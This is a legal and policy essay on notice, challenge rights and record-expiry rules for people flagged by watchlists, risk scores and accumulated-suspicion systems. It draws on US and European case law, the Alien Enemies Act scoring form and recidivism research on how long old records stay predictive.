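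In *Elhady v. Kable*, twenty-three citizens who believed they were on the government's terrorist watchlist sued. Most described airport delays of an hour or less, but one, Elhady, said border officers had handcuffed him and questioned him for hours in a very cold room, without shoes or a jacket, until he passed out. A trial judge in the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the plaintiffs in 2019. He found that the list burdened their travel and labelled them as suspected terrorists, and that the government's redress programme gave them no real chance to answer.

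The Fourth Circuit reversed this unanimously. It held that nobody has a right to travel without delay, and that a person who cannot fly easily can still drive. It also held that sharing the list among agencies was not public disclosure, and that the travellers had not proved that they had lost a job, a licence or a gun because of the list. The judges noted that New Jersey bars listed people from buying guns, so someone the state had refused would have a better case. They also left listed people free to sue over particular searches and detentions.

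The court had good reasons to be cautious about a challenge to the whole programme, since many of the travellers had flown without trouble. But a listed person already cannot answer, because the government will not confirm that he is on the list. Under the court's reasoning on reputation, he also has no right to answer, because the government has not told the public that he is listed. *Elhady Reversed*, an essay in the *George Washington Law Review*, argues that courts discount real harm and a high risk of error because they routinely defer to national security claims.

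Americans on the No Fly List, who cannot board a plane, get more notice and more chance to answer. Federal trial judges in Oregon and Virginia ruled in 2014 and 2015 that the old redress process was inadequate for them. The government now confirms whether they are on the list and may summarise its reasons, and they can reply in writing and go to court. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found the new process adequate. *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) objects that officials can still withhold the reasons on security grounds. The two groups add that travellers whom border software has flagged as a risk cannot even get confirmation that they were flagged.

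Even people who get off a watchlist may never learn why they were on it. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help him get off it if he informed on his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused and ended up living in Sweden. In 2016, the government took him off the list and asked the court to dismiss his lawsuit. Eight years later, in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue, because the government had promised only not to relist him based on what it then knew, which did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again. Justice Alito added that the ruling did not oblige officials to disclose classified information.

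Outside bodies have pressed for better checks. GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies in March 2025, according to its *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025). A House bill introduced in August 2025 (text on Bill Sponsor) would require Homeland Security to check its nominations for errors and audit those of Americans every year. People would not learn from the checks or the audits that they are listed. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had recommended more notice, over the objection of one member, Beth Williams. She is now the only member, after President Trump removed the three Democrats, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

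### A list that agencies must check

Craig and Wendy Humphries met the requirement set by *Paul v. Davis*. In 2001 Craig's fifteen-year-old daughter accused the couple of abuse. Police arrested them, and the authorities temporarily took their other children. A criminal court later declared the couple factually innocent, and a juvenile court found the accusation untrue. California still kept them on its Child Abuse Central Index as a "substantiated" case, and their only real remedy was to ask the detective who had reported them to change his mind.

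In *Humphries v. Los Angeles County* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that California violated due process by listing people in its child abuse index without a fair way to challenge the listing. The listing met the "stigma-plus" test because an accusation of child abuse is among the most damaging labels, and state law required agencies to check the index before granting certain licences and jobs. The judges applied the *Mathews* test and found a high risk of error, partly because an investigator needed only some credible evidence to call a report substantiated. They also found that the government would lose little by hearing from the people it listed. California later limited the index to substantiated reports and gave listed people a right to a hearing.

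In *Humphries* the law required agencies to consult the list, whereas in *Elhady* the Fourth Circuit thought the watchlist only gave information to people who then made their own decisions. This difference matters for drafting laws on risk scores, because an agency could avoid owing anyone a hearing by calling its score optional. A judge should look at what officers do when they see the score, since an officer who always stops the cars at the top of a list treats the list as an order.

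### The Alien Enemies Act checklist

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Officers used a form called the Alien Enemy Validation Guide to decide who belonged to it:

| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Admitting membership | 10 |
| Tattoos denoting membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Insignia, drawings or clothes known to show allegiance | 4 |
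| Appearing in a group photograph with two or more known members | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

Officers classified a man with eight points as an alien enemy, and could choose to do the same for someone with six or seven after consulting a supervisor and the agency's lawyers. A tattoo and a style of dress were enough to reach eight points, although the form's instructions were to consult before relying on symbols and associations alone. Suppose that 1 in 100 Venezuelan detainees belonged to the gang, and that each of these two signs was three times as common among members as among others. Even if the signs were independent, a man with both would have only about an 8% chance of being a member. They probably aren't independent, because someone who likes a basketball team may wear its logo on both his arm and his shirt.

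On 15 March the government flew more than 100 men to a prison in El Salvador under the Act. The men had no real opportunity to dispute their scores before they left.

The Supreme Court addressed the lack of notice twice. On 7 April, in *Trump v. J.G.G.*, it held 5–4 that detainees must bring their challenges where the government holds them. It also lifted the temporary orders that James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, had issued to block removals under the Act. But all nine justices agreed that detainees must get notice in time to go to court before the government removes them. Officials in Texas then gave men about a day's notice, without explaining how to contest their removal. On 16 May, in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, the Court held 7–2 that this "surely does not pass muster". It sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, to decide what notice was due.

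In September 2025 a panel of that court ruled 2–1 that the president could not use the Act in this way, because there had been no invasion or predatory incursion. The panel did accept the government's revised procedure, which gave detainees seven days' notice. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which set the panel's ruling aside. The Washington case continued after El Salvador sent the prisoners to Venezuela in a July exchange, and in December Boasberg ruled that the government had denied them due process and still owed them a way to challenge their designation.

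Seven days' notice is much better than one, but the Supreme Court's rulings covered timing and access to a judge, not what evidence the government must disclose. A man who learns only that officers consider him a gang member cannot tell whether he has to explain a tattoo, a cousin or a photograph.

### Security clearances

The government also monitors several million people with security clearances, and it does tell them why it doubts them. Under continuous vetting, software regularly checks their criminal, financial and other records, so agencies don't wait five or ten years for a new investigation. When an alert appears, staff first confirm that it concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. If the agency then moves to revoke the clearance, a 1995 executive order entitles the holder to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits and, on request, the documents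 behind it. The order also lets the holder reply, appear in person and appeal to a panel.

The rules also list innocent explanations that officials must consider. Debts count for less if they came from illness, divorce or the loss of a job, and most misconduct matters less as time passes. The list gives people a standard way to present evidence in their favour, and no public rule provides one for the Border Patrol's pattern flags.

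The process has serious limits. Officials resolve doubts in favour of security, and people may go months without work while they wait for a decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts generally will not review whether a refusal was correct. A president can also bypass the procedure, as Trump did in 2025 when he revoked the clearances of critics and lawyers. Unlike drivers, clearance holders know about the monitoring and agreed to it, so an explanation reveals less.

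The systems compare as follows:

| System | What the person learns | What the person can contest | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border Patrol pattern flag | Usually only a traffic offence | The traffic offence, and the stop itself if the true reason emerges | A court, if there is a case |
| Watchlist, other than No Fly | That officials have reviewed the complaint | The travel problem, by written inquiry | The agencies that run the list |
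| No Fly List, for Americans | Whether they are listed, and sometimes a summary of reasons | The listing, in writing and then in court | The head of TSA, then judges |
| Alien Enemies Act, revised procedure | The designation, seven days before removal | The designation and the use of the Act | A federal judge |
| Security clearance | Written reasons and supporting documents | Each reason, in writing and in person | Agency officials, then an appeal panel |

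Chicago's police offered no appeal at all against their gang labels when the city's inspector general examined them.

### Why years of weak signals are hard to answer

Someone accused of a robbery can show that he was elsewhere, but someone accused of a suspicious pattern usually agrees that the trips and payments took place and disputes only what they mean. The woman with 17 signals could answer all of them by proving that her mother was ill, but only if she learned that her visits to the border were the problem. If the notice mentioned only "travel patterns", she would have to guess which trips to explain.

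The agency can also keep evidence more easily than the person can. A camera system may still have the time and place of a drive from four years ago, but the driver has probably lost the receipt and may not remember the day, and the friend she visited may have moved away. If the agency waits until the total passes a threshold and then asks about all the signals at once, it lets the evidence for innocent explanations disappear.

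In a pretext stop, police don't tell the driver the real reason for the stop. Laperruque calls this parallel construction, in which police build a separate public justification for something they learned another way. A driver who leaves with a warning has no court case in which to ask for the real reason. A driver who faces charges will probably plead guilty, as most American defendants do, and in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not disclose evidence that would discredit their witnesses before making a plea agreement.

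Even when a lawyer can ask what a lead was based on, the witness may not know. The ICE officer in Oregon could not say what data lay behind his ELITE lead, and the people who could explain it did not testify. Cross-examination tests a witness's own reasons, and this officer had none for choosing that place.

Language models add a further difficulty because the same model can give different answers to the same question, and companies replace models often. If an agency asks a model about a file and saves only the reply "suspicious", nobody can later find out how often the model would have given that reply. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve this, because the explanation is new text that may not match what produced the answer. The agency would have to save the documents, the exact request, the version of the model and every answer, including those it did not use. A defence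 expert could then run the request 100 times and see how often the model replied "suspicious".

### Remedies and official objections

The most direct remedy is to disclose the signals to the person. A useful notice would list each trip, payment or contact with its date, the source of the record, and the rule that made it count as a signal. The person could then correct a misread plate, explain a habit, or show that five entries came from one event.

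A log should record each search by an officer and each automatic check, with the reason and the result, so that a defence lawyer can compare a driver's hits with the number of checks made. It would also expose searches made for no reason, like the one the Oklahoma judge found in Melissa Kyle's case.

A third remedy is to require a named official to restate the case without the score before anyone acts on it. The official would open the original records, write down the specific facts and sign the statement. The official would also have to show where he checked those facts, so that he could not simply copy the software's signals and present them as his own reasons. The Oregon officer could not have completed such a statement. If the facts did not meet the legal standard, nobody would make the stop or refuse the application.

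The government's strongest objection is that notice would tip off real suspects. The Fourth Circuit accepted that a terrorist group that knew which of its operatives were off the watchlist could send them through an airport while helping the others avoid detection. The objection is sound for a live investigation, but weaker where people can already tell from their screening that they are listed. If airports picked 1 ordinary passenger in 20 for extra screening and nearly always picked listed ones, someone picked on three flights out of three could be fairly sure of being listed, since this would happen by chance to only 1 ordinary passenger in 8,000. In practice, the *Elhady* travellers often passed without trouble, so real suspects would find it harder to tell whether they were listed.

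Delaying notice can answer much of this objection. When police tap a phone under federal law, a judge must normally notify the people named in the order within 90 days after the tap ends, but may postpone the notice for good cause. Pattern monitoring has no natural end, so a legislature would have to set a date by which the agency must act, tell the person, or obtain a judge's permission to wait.

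Officials also want to protect their sources. A notice may endanger an informant if it repeats something only he could have known, and a map of cameras would help smugglers. But officials can often describe evidence without revealing how they got it. The ACLU and Brennan Center cite estimates that 50% to 90% of classified documents could safely be public.

When a source needs protection, a court can give the person a summary. In Britain, control orders could confine a terrorist suspect to his home for much of the day on the basis of secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, could read the evidence but then generally could not discuss it with him. In 2009 the House of Lords, following the European Court of Human Rights, held that the suspect must know enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions, even if the government then had to disclose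 some secrets or drop the order.

Congress wrote a similar idea into law in 1996, when it created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court so that prosecutors could use classified evidence in deportation cases. The judge must normally approve an unclassified summary good enough for the person to prepare a defence, and the government must show that its case is more likely true than not. The court went unused for three decades and held its first hearing in July 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Alien Terrorist Removal Court holds its first-ever hearing after 30 years*). That case had ended by mid-September (Dawgert and Vladeck, 2026, *The Latest from the Alien Terrorist Removal Court*). One case is too few to judge how well the summaries work.

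The cost depends on how many people a system flags. The watchlist's redress programme receives about 15,000 inquiries a year, and 98% of them have no connection to anyone on the list. If each of the other 300 took 40 hours of staff time, about seven full-time employees could handle them. The imaginary system with 10,098 flags would need about 224. An agency that finds this too expensive could flag fewer people, and it would save the most by eliminating false flags.

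### Europe's ban on predicting crime from profiling

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, even if the person is given notice. Profiling means automatically analysing personal data to evaluate someone, and it can include data on their movements and finances. The ban aims to protect the presumption of innocence, so that police judge people on what they have done rather than on what people like them tend to do.

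The ban has wide exceptions. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Police who have found a suspect's fingerprints at a burglary can therefore use AI to help analyse his records. According to the Act's preamble, the ban also does not cover tools that predict where customs officers will find drugs, for example from known smuggling routes, or tools that detect fraud by companies from suspicious transactions. The Act itself does not apply to systems used only for national security.

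The word "solely" will probably cause the most argument. Software that ranked every driver on a motorway by how closely their trips resembled a smuggler's would seem to fall within the ban. An agency could reply that it was looking for drugs already on the road rather than predicting a crime, or that an analyst reviewed each result. If a court accepted an analyst's glance at the same trips as a separate assessment, little of the ban would remain. The exception requires facts directly linked to a crime, and rental cars and short trips to the border are not such facts, however many a record contains.

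## Setting when a record expires

People who never learn that a record about them exists cannot challenge it. Their main protection is the retention period, the time an agency may keep a record before it must review or delete it. This period should depend on how long the record stays informative. Nobody has published that figure for records of trips, payments or contacts, but criminologists have measured how long an old arrest continues to predict a new one.

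### How long an old arrest predicts a new one

*Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway, 2006) used police records on 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958 to compare men with an old arrest and none since to men with no arrests. The difference in risk shrank quickly, and after five years it was small but still statistically significant. Kurlychek wrote in a summary that someone who offended six or seven years ago looks very similar in risk to someone who never offended.

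Sedgwick (2010) disputed this on behalf of a trade association for background-check companies in *Overview of Selected Current Research on the Usefulness of Criminal Background Check*. He pointed out that a man with one arrest at 18 and none since still had a 7.2% chance of arrest at 25 or 26, five and a half times the risk for men with no earlier arrest (about 1.3%). An employer might reasonably ignore a difference of six percentage points, but an analyst who compares likelihoods would still be right to give the old arrest some weight.

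Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, had a much larger sample. They followed more than 88,000 people whom New York police first arrested as adults in 1980, with 27 years of records. For three offences, they calculated how long a person had to go without another arrest before the yearly risk fell to the average for New Yorkers of the same age:

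| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

The average includes people with recent arrests, so it is an easy standard to meet. The risk for people with a record came close to that of people who had never been arrested, but was still higher after 20 years, so Blumstein and Nakamura asked when the two were close enough. If an employer accepts a yearly risk five percentage points higher, an 18-year-old must wait 4.8 years after a property offence and 8.0 years after a violent one. Five points is a generous allowance, because the risk for people with no arrest was below 3% even at 16.

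Studies of convictions give similar or longer periods. *The Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks* (Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland, 2011) followed people convicted in the Netherlands in 1977. Young first-time offenders needed about ten years without a conviction before their risk of a new one resembled that of people with no record. Older offenders needed less time, while people with long criminal histories needed more than 20 years or never reached that point. *Providing Another Chance* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) analysed the North Carolina convictions of more than a million people. After enough time without a new conviction, even the people who started at the highest risk had a similar risk to those who started at the lowest.

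A trip or a payment is much weaker evidence than an arrest. Blumstein and Nakamura expected people with convictions to take longer to reach average risk than people whose cases courts had dismissed, because some people in the second group had done nothing. By the same reasoning, a signal that never led to an accusation should lose its value sooner than an arrest does. Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway used police contacts instead of arrests, for people born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin. After about seven years, they found little or no difference in risk between people with an old record and people with none.

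That is the closest evidence available on weak signals, and it makes seven years look like an upper limit. An agency that wants to keep a signal longer should have to show that the signal still separates the guilty from the innocent. It could take the signals it recorded one, three and five years before proven smuggling cases and check how much more common each was among the smugglers than among other drivers.

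### The federal five-year limit

The United States already has an expiry rule for some police intelligence. *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2009), Part 23 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the five-year checks that Texas missed. It covers databases that agencies share and run with certain federal grants. An agency may enter a person only if it has reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime, and it may enter only information relevant to that crime. Reasonable suspicion here means enough facts for a trained officer to believe there is a reasonable possibility of involvement. Before the retention period ends, after five years at most, a reviewer must either confirm that the record still meets the standard or delete it. A reviewer who keeps a record must note their name, the date and the reason.

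The Office of Justice Programs' *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993) explains these limits by noting that criminal intelligence is partly conjecture, that it may circulate widely, and that suspects cannot look at it to check its accuracy. All three reasons apply at least as strongly to a pattern of trips.

But Part 23 does not cover most of the material that accumulated suspicion is built from. According to NCIRC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the official guidance, it excludes tips, cards from street interviews and suspicious activity reports. Officers can search those files together with the intelligence database, as long as the screen shows which is which. Raw plate readings are presumably excluded too. So a record that meets the reasonable suspicion standard must pass a review within five years or be deleted, while Part 23 sets no time limit for a record too weak to meet that standard.

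The guidance also relaxes the standard for gangs. Once a gang is in the database, an agency may enter its members without suspecting each one individually. If the gang's own entry lapses, the agency must delete its members' entries or justify each one separately. A man who left a gang years ago could stay listed because other people keep the gang active.

In *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2008), the Office of Justice Programs proposed to raise the limit on keeping a record from five years, where it remains today, to ten, and to exclude time the person spent in prison. It argued that terrorists may plan for longer than five years, and that police might need the file when a prisoner was released.

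### When a new contact restarts the clock

An agency can renew a record any number of times. Under the federal rule, a mere contact with police should not justify renewal, because the agency must find that the person is still reasonably suspected of current crime, and updated personal details alone do not show that. However, a new criminal associate can support a renewal. The 1993 commentary also accepts "subject believed still active in jurisdiction" as an explanation for keeping a record, which an officer could write about anyone who still lives nearby.

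Some databases have looser rules or practices. In the gang databases of California and New York, a further contact could be enough to keep someone listed.

Suppose officers record a boy at 15 for standing with a listed gang member, and then record a similar contact every three years. If each contact restarts a five-year clock for the whole record, the record never expires. At 45 he has 11 entries, the oldest 30 years old, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. If each entry instead expired five years after its own date, his file would never hold more than two.

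Real contacts come at irregular intervals, so some people will have a lucky gap of five years. If contacts arrive at random, with an average of *a* years between them, the average time until the record expires is

time on file = a × (e^(5/a) − 1)

| Average time between contacts | Average time on file |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.5 years |
| 5 years | 8.6 years |
| 3 years | 13 years |
| 2 years | 22 years |
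| 1 year | 147 years |

When each police contact renews a record, someone whom police record once a year stays on file 11 times as long as someone they record once every three years. The same rule applies to everyone, but in effect it keeps people on heavily patrolled streets on file for life. The simplest fix is to let only new evidence of a crime renew a record, and to ignore contacts that officers started themselves.

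### European limits on records of unconvicted people

In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether police may keep data on people whom no court has convicted. Police had arrested a boy of 11 for attempted robbery and a man for harassing his partner. A court acquitted the boy, and prosecutors dropped the case against the man, but police kept their fingerprints and DNA, which English law let them do indefinitely. The judges ruled unanimously that this violated the right to private life. They objected that the power was blanket and indiscriminate, since it ignored the person's age, the seriousness of the offence and the outcome of the case. They also worried that treating innocent people's data like that of convicts would stigmatise them.

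Parliament then set a time limit for keeping the DNA profiles of people charged with a serious offence but not convicted. The police can normally keep such a profile for three years, and a court can extend that by two years.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) is closer to accumulated suspicion, because it concerned a record of lawful acts. John Catt had campaigned for peace since 1948. In 2005 he began attending demonstrations organised by a group with a violent element, and police put him on a database of "domestic extremism". He had no convictions, and the court's note on the case, *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), describes the risk of his becoming violent as remote. The entries usually recorded his name, date of birth, address and attendance at an event, according to ROL Platform's *Violation of the right to privacy regarding the protection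 of sensitive personal*.

The UK Supreme Court had upheld the record by four votes to one in 2015, as Privacy International's *Catt v the United Kingdom* recounts, but the European judges unanimously disagreed. White (2019) stresses in *Case Comment* that they thought police had good reason to collect the data but not to keep them. The rules set a minimum of six years before a scheduled review but no maximum, and the judges could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the record meaningfully. Catt was 94 by then, and the entries revealed his political opinions, which deserve extra protection.

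The British government also argued that finding and editing his entries in the database would be too much work. The court answered that a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty as a reason to keep everything. An agency that feeds records into a language model or a trained classifier should expect the same answer. However, the court did not say how many years a record may be kept, and a record of border crossings would not receive the extra protection that the court gave to political views.

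### Four designs for expiry

Legislators can choose among four basic designs, or combine them:

| Design | Advantage | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion on a fixed date | Needs no judgment and no staff | Destroys useful records along with useless ones |
| Gradual loss of weight | Matches how evidence ages | Nobody has measured the right rate |
| Review by someone who must justify keeping the record | Can take account of the particular case | Reviewers approve nearly everything |
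| Sealing | Keeps the record for rare, serious needs | Police can often still see it |

Deletion on a fixed date is the easiest design to audit, although California's faulty deletion dates show that an agency still has to test the software. A less obvious problem arises when different records have different deletion dates. Suppose a company deletes all plate sightings after seven days, but an agency copies each suspicious sighting to a file that it keeps for five years. Once the ordinary trips are deleted, a hits-only record remains. The EU's passenger rule has a similar effect because after six months countries may keep only the data of passengers who appear to be a risk. An agency can avoid this problem by keeping a count of its checks for as long as it keeps the hits.

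If signals lose weight gradually, a four-year-old signal counts for less than a new one. Bushway and colleagues propose the equivalent for criminal records, which they call the reset principle: whoever runs a background check should estimate the person's risk as of the day of the check, not the day of the last conviction. Years without a conviction then count in the person's favour, and monitoring checks that found nothing should too.

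Suppose a signal loses half its weight every two years. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 when new would have a ratio of 1.41 after two years, 1.19 after four and 1.09 after six. The man with one contact every three years would never have a combined ratio above 3, whereas without any loss of weight his 11 contacts would multiply the odds by 2,048. But someone with a contact every month would eventually have a record weighing as much as about 35 new signals, so expiry does not protect people who are checked often unless the agency also adjusts for how often it checks them. The two-year figure is a guess. An agency that chose ten years would get very different scores, and an outsider could not easily tell which figure it used.

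How well review works depends on what happens to a record if the reviewer does nothing. New York's detective had about a minute for each entry, and keeping it was the easy choice. The system should delete a record automatically unless a named person writes down a new fact that points to a crime, and after a set number of renewals only a judge should be able to extend it. This would also limit the agency's workload, because staff would review only the records they wanted to keep.

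Sealing hides a record without destroying it. Blumstein and Nakamura cite research showing that even records that courts have ordered expunged almost always remain available to police. Sealing may help someone looking for a job, but accumulated suspicion does its harm mainly when an officer sees it. A useful seal would keep the record out of all routine searches and scores, and would open only on a judge's order for a named crime.

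### Copies, summaries and trained models

None of these designs works if the information survives somewhere else. Part 23 requires an agency to tell recipients about errors and corrections, but does not mention expired records. Suppose an agency has shared a record with 20 others, and each independently has a 5% chance of failing to delete its copy. The chance that at least one copy survives is 64%. It would be safer to let other agencies query the original database instead of sending them copies, so that one deletion takes effect everywhere. Copies held by companies are harder to delete. Blumstein and Nakamura want states that seal or expunge old criminal records to make background-check companies erase them too, but note that the companies may have a First Amendment right to the information.

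An AI summary can extend how long an agency keeps information about someone, even without any new contact. If a language model reads five years of reports and writes "long-standing pattern of suspicious travel", the summary has today's date. An agency that counts from that date keeps information about the oldest trip for another five years, and nobody can check the phrase once the reports are deleted. Each summary should therefore expire as soon as any record it relies on does, and the agency can then generate a new one from the remaining records. Under the 1993 commentary, which is a partial precedent, agencies may not store products of unevaluated bulk data in an intelligence system until someone has checked that the information meets the entry standard.

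If an agency trains a classifier on the movements of 50 suspected couriers and later clears ten of them, deleting their files does not change the classifier, which will go on flagging people who travel as those ten did. The agency has to retrain it without their data. Regulators can also order a company to delete a trained model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

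### Old records and cold cases

Police often object that nobody knows in advance which old record will solve a crime. The Code of Federal Regulations contains the same argument, in a rule that exempts the FBI from a legal duty to keep certain records accurate, relevant and timely. The rule's stated reason is that "seemingly irrelevant or untimely information may acquire new significance" as an investigation goes on.

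The case of Peter Sutcliffe, who murdered 13 women in northern England between 1975 and 1980, is a good example for the argument. Police interviewed him nine times during the investigation. They had traced a banknote from a victim's handbag to a group of employers that included his, and had repeatedly recorded his car in red-light districts. Each fact also fitted many innocent men, and police failed to connect the facts because their card index was overloaded. A system that combined them might have saved lives. But police were investigating known murders, and a five-year limit would have kept all nine interviews, since the first was little more than three years old when officers arrested him in January 1981.

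Other cold cases rely on evidence from the crime itself. California police identified Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer, in 2018 with DNA that investigators had kept since his crimes decades earlier. A time limit on files about suspects need not apply to evidence from an unsolved murder, because that evidence belongs to the case and not to any one person's record.

In *S. and Marper*, the British government produced figures on how many crime scenes it had linked to DNA that police would have had to destroy under an earlier law. The judges were not persuaded because the figures did not show how many convictions had depended on keeping the samples of unconvicted people, or whether police had needed to keep them indefinitely. An agency that wants a longer retention period could supply the missing numbers by recording how old each stored signal was when it helped to solve a case. If nearly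 all the useful signals were less than two years old, a five-year limit would be more than long enough.
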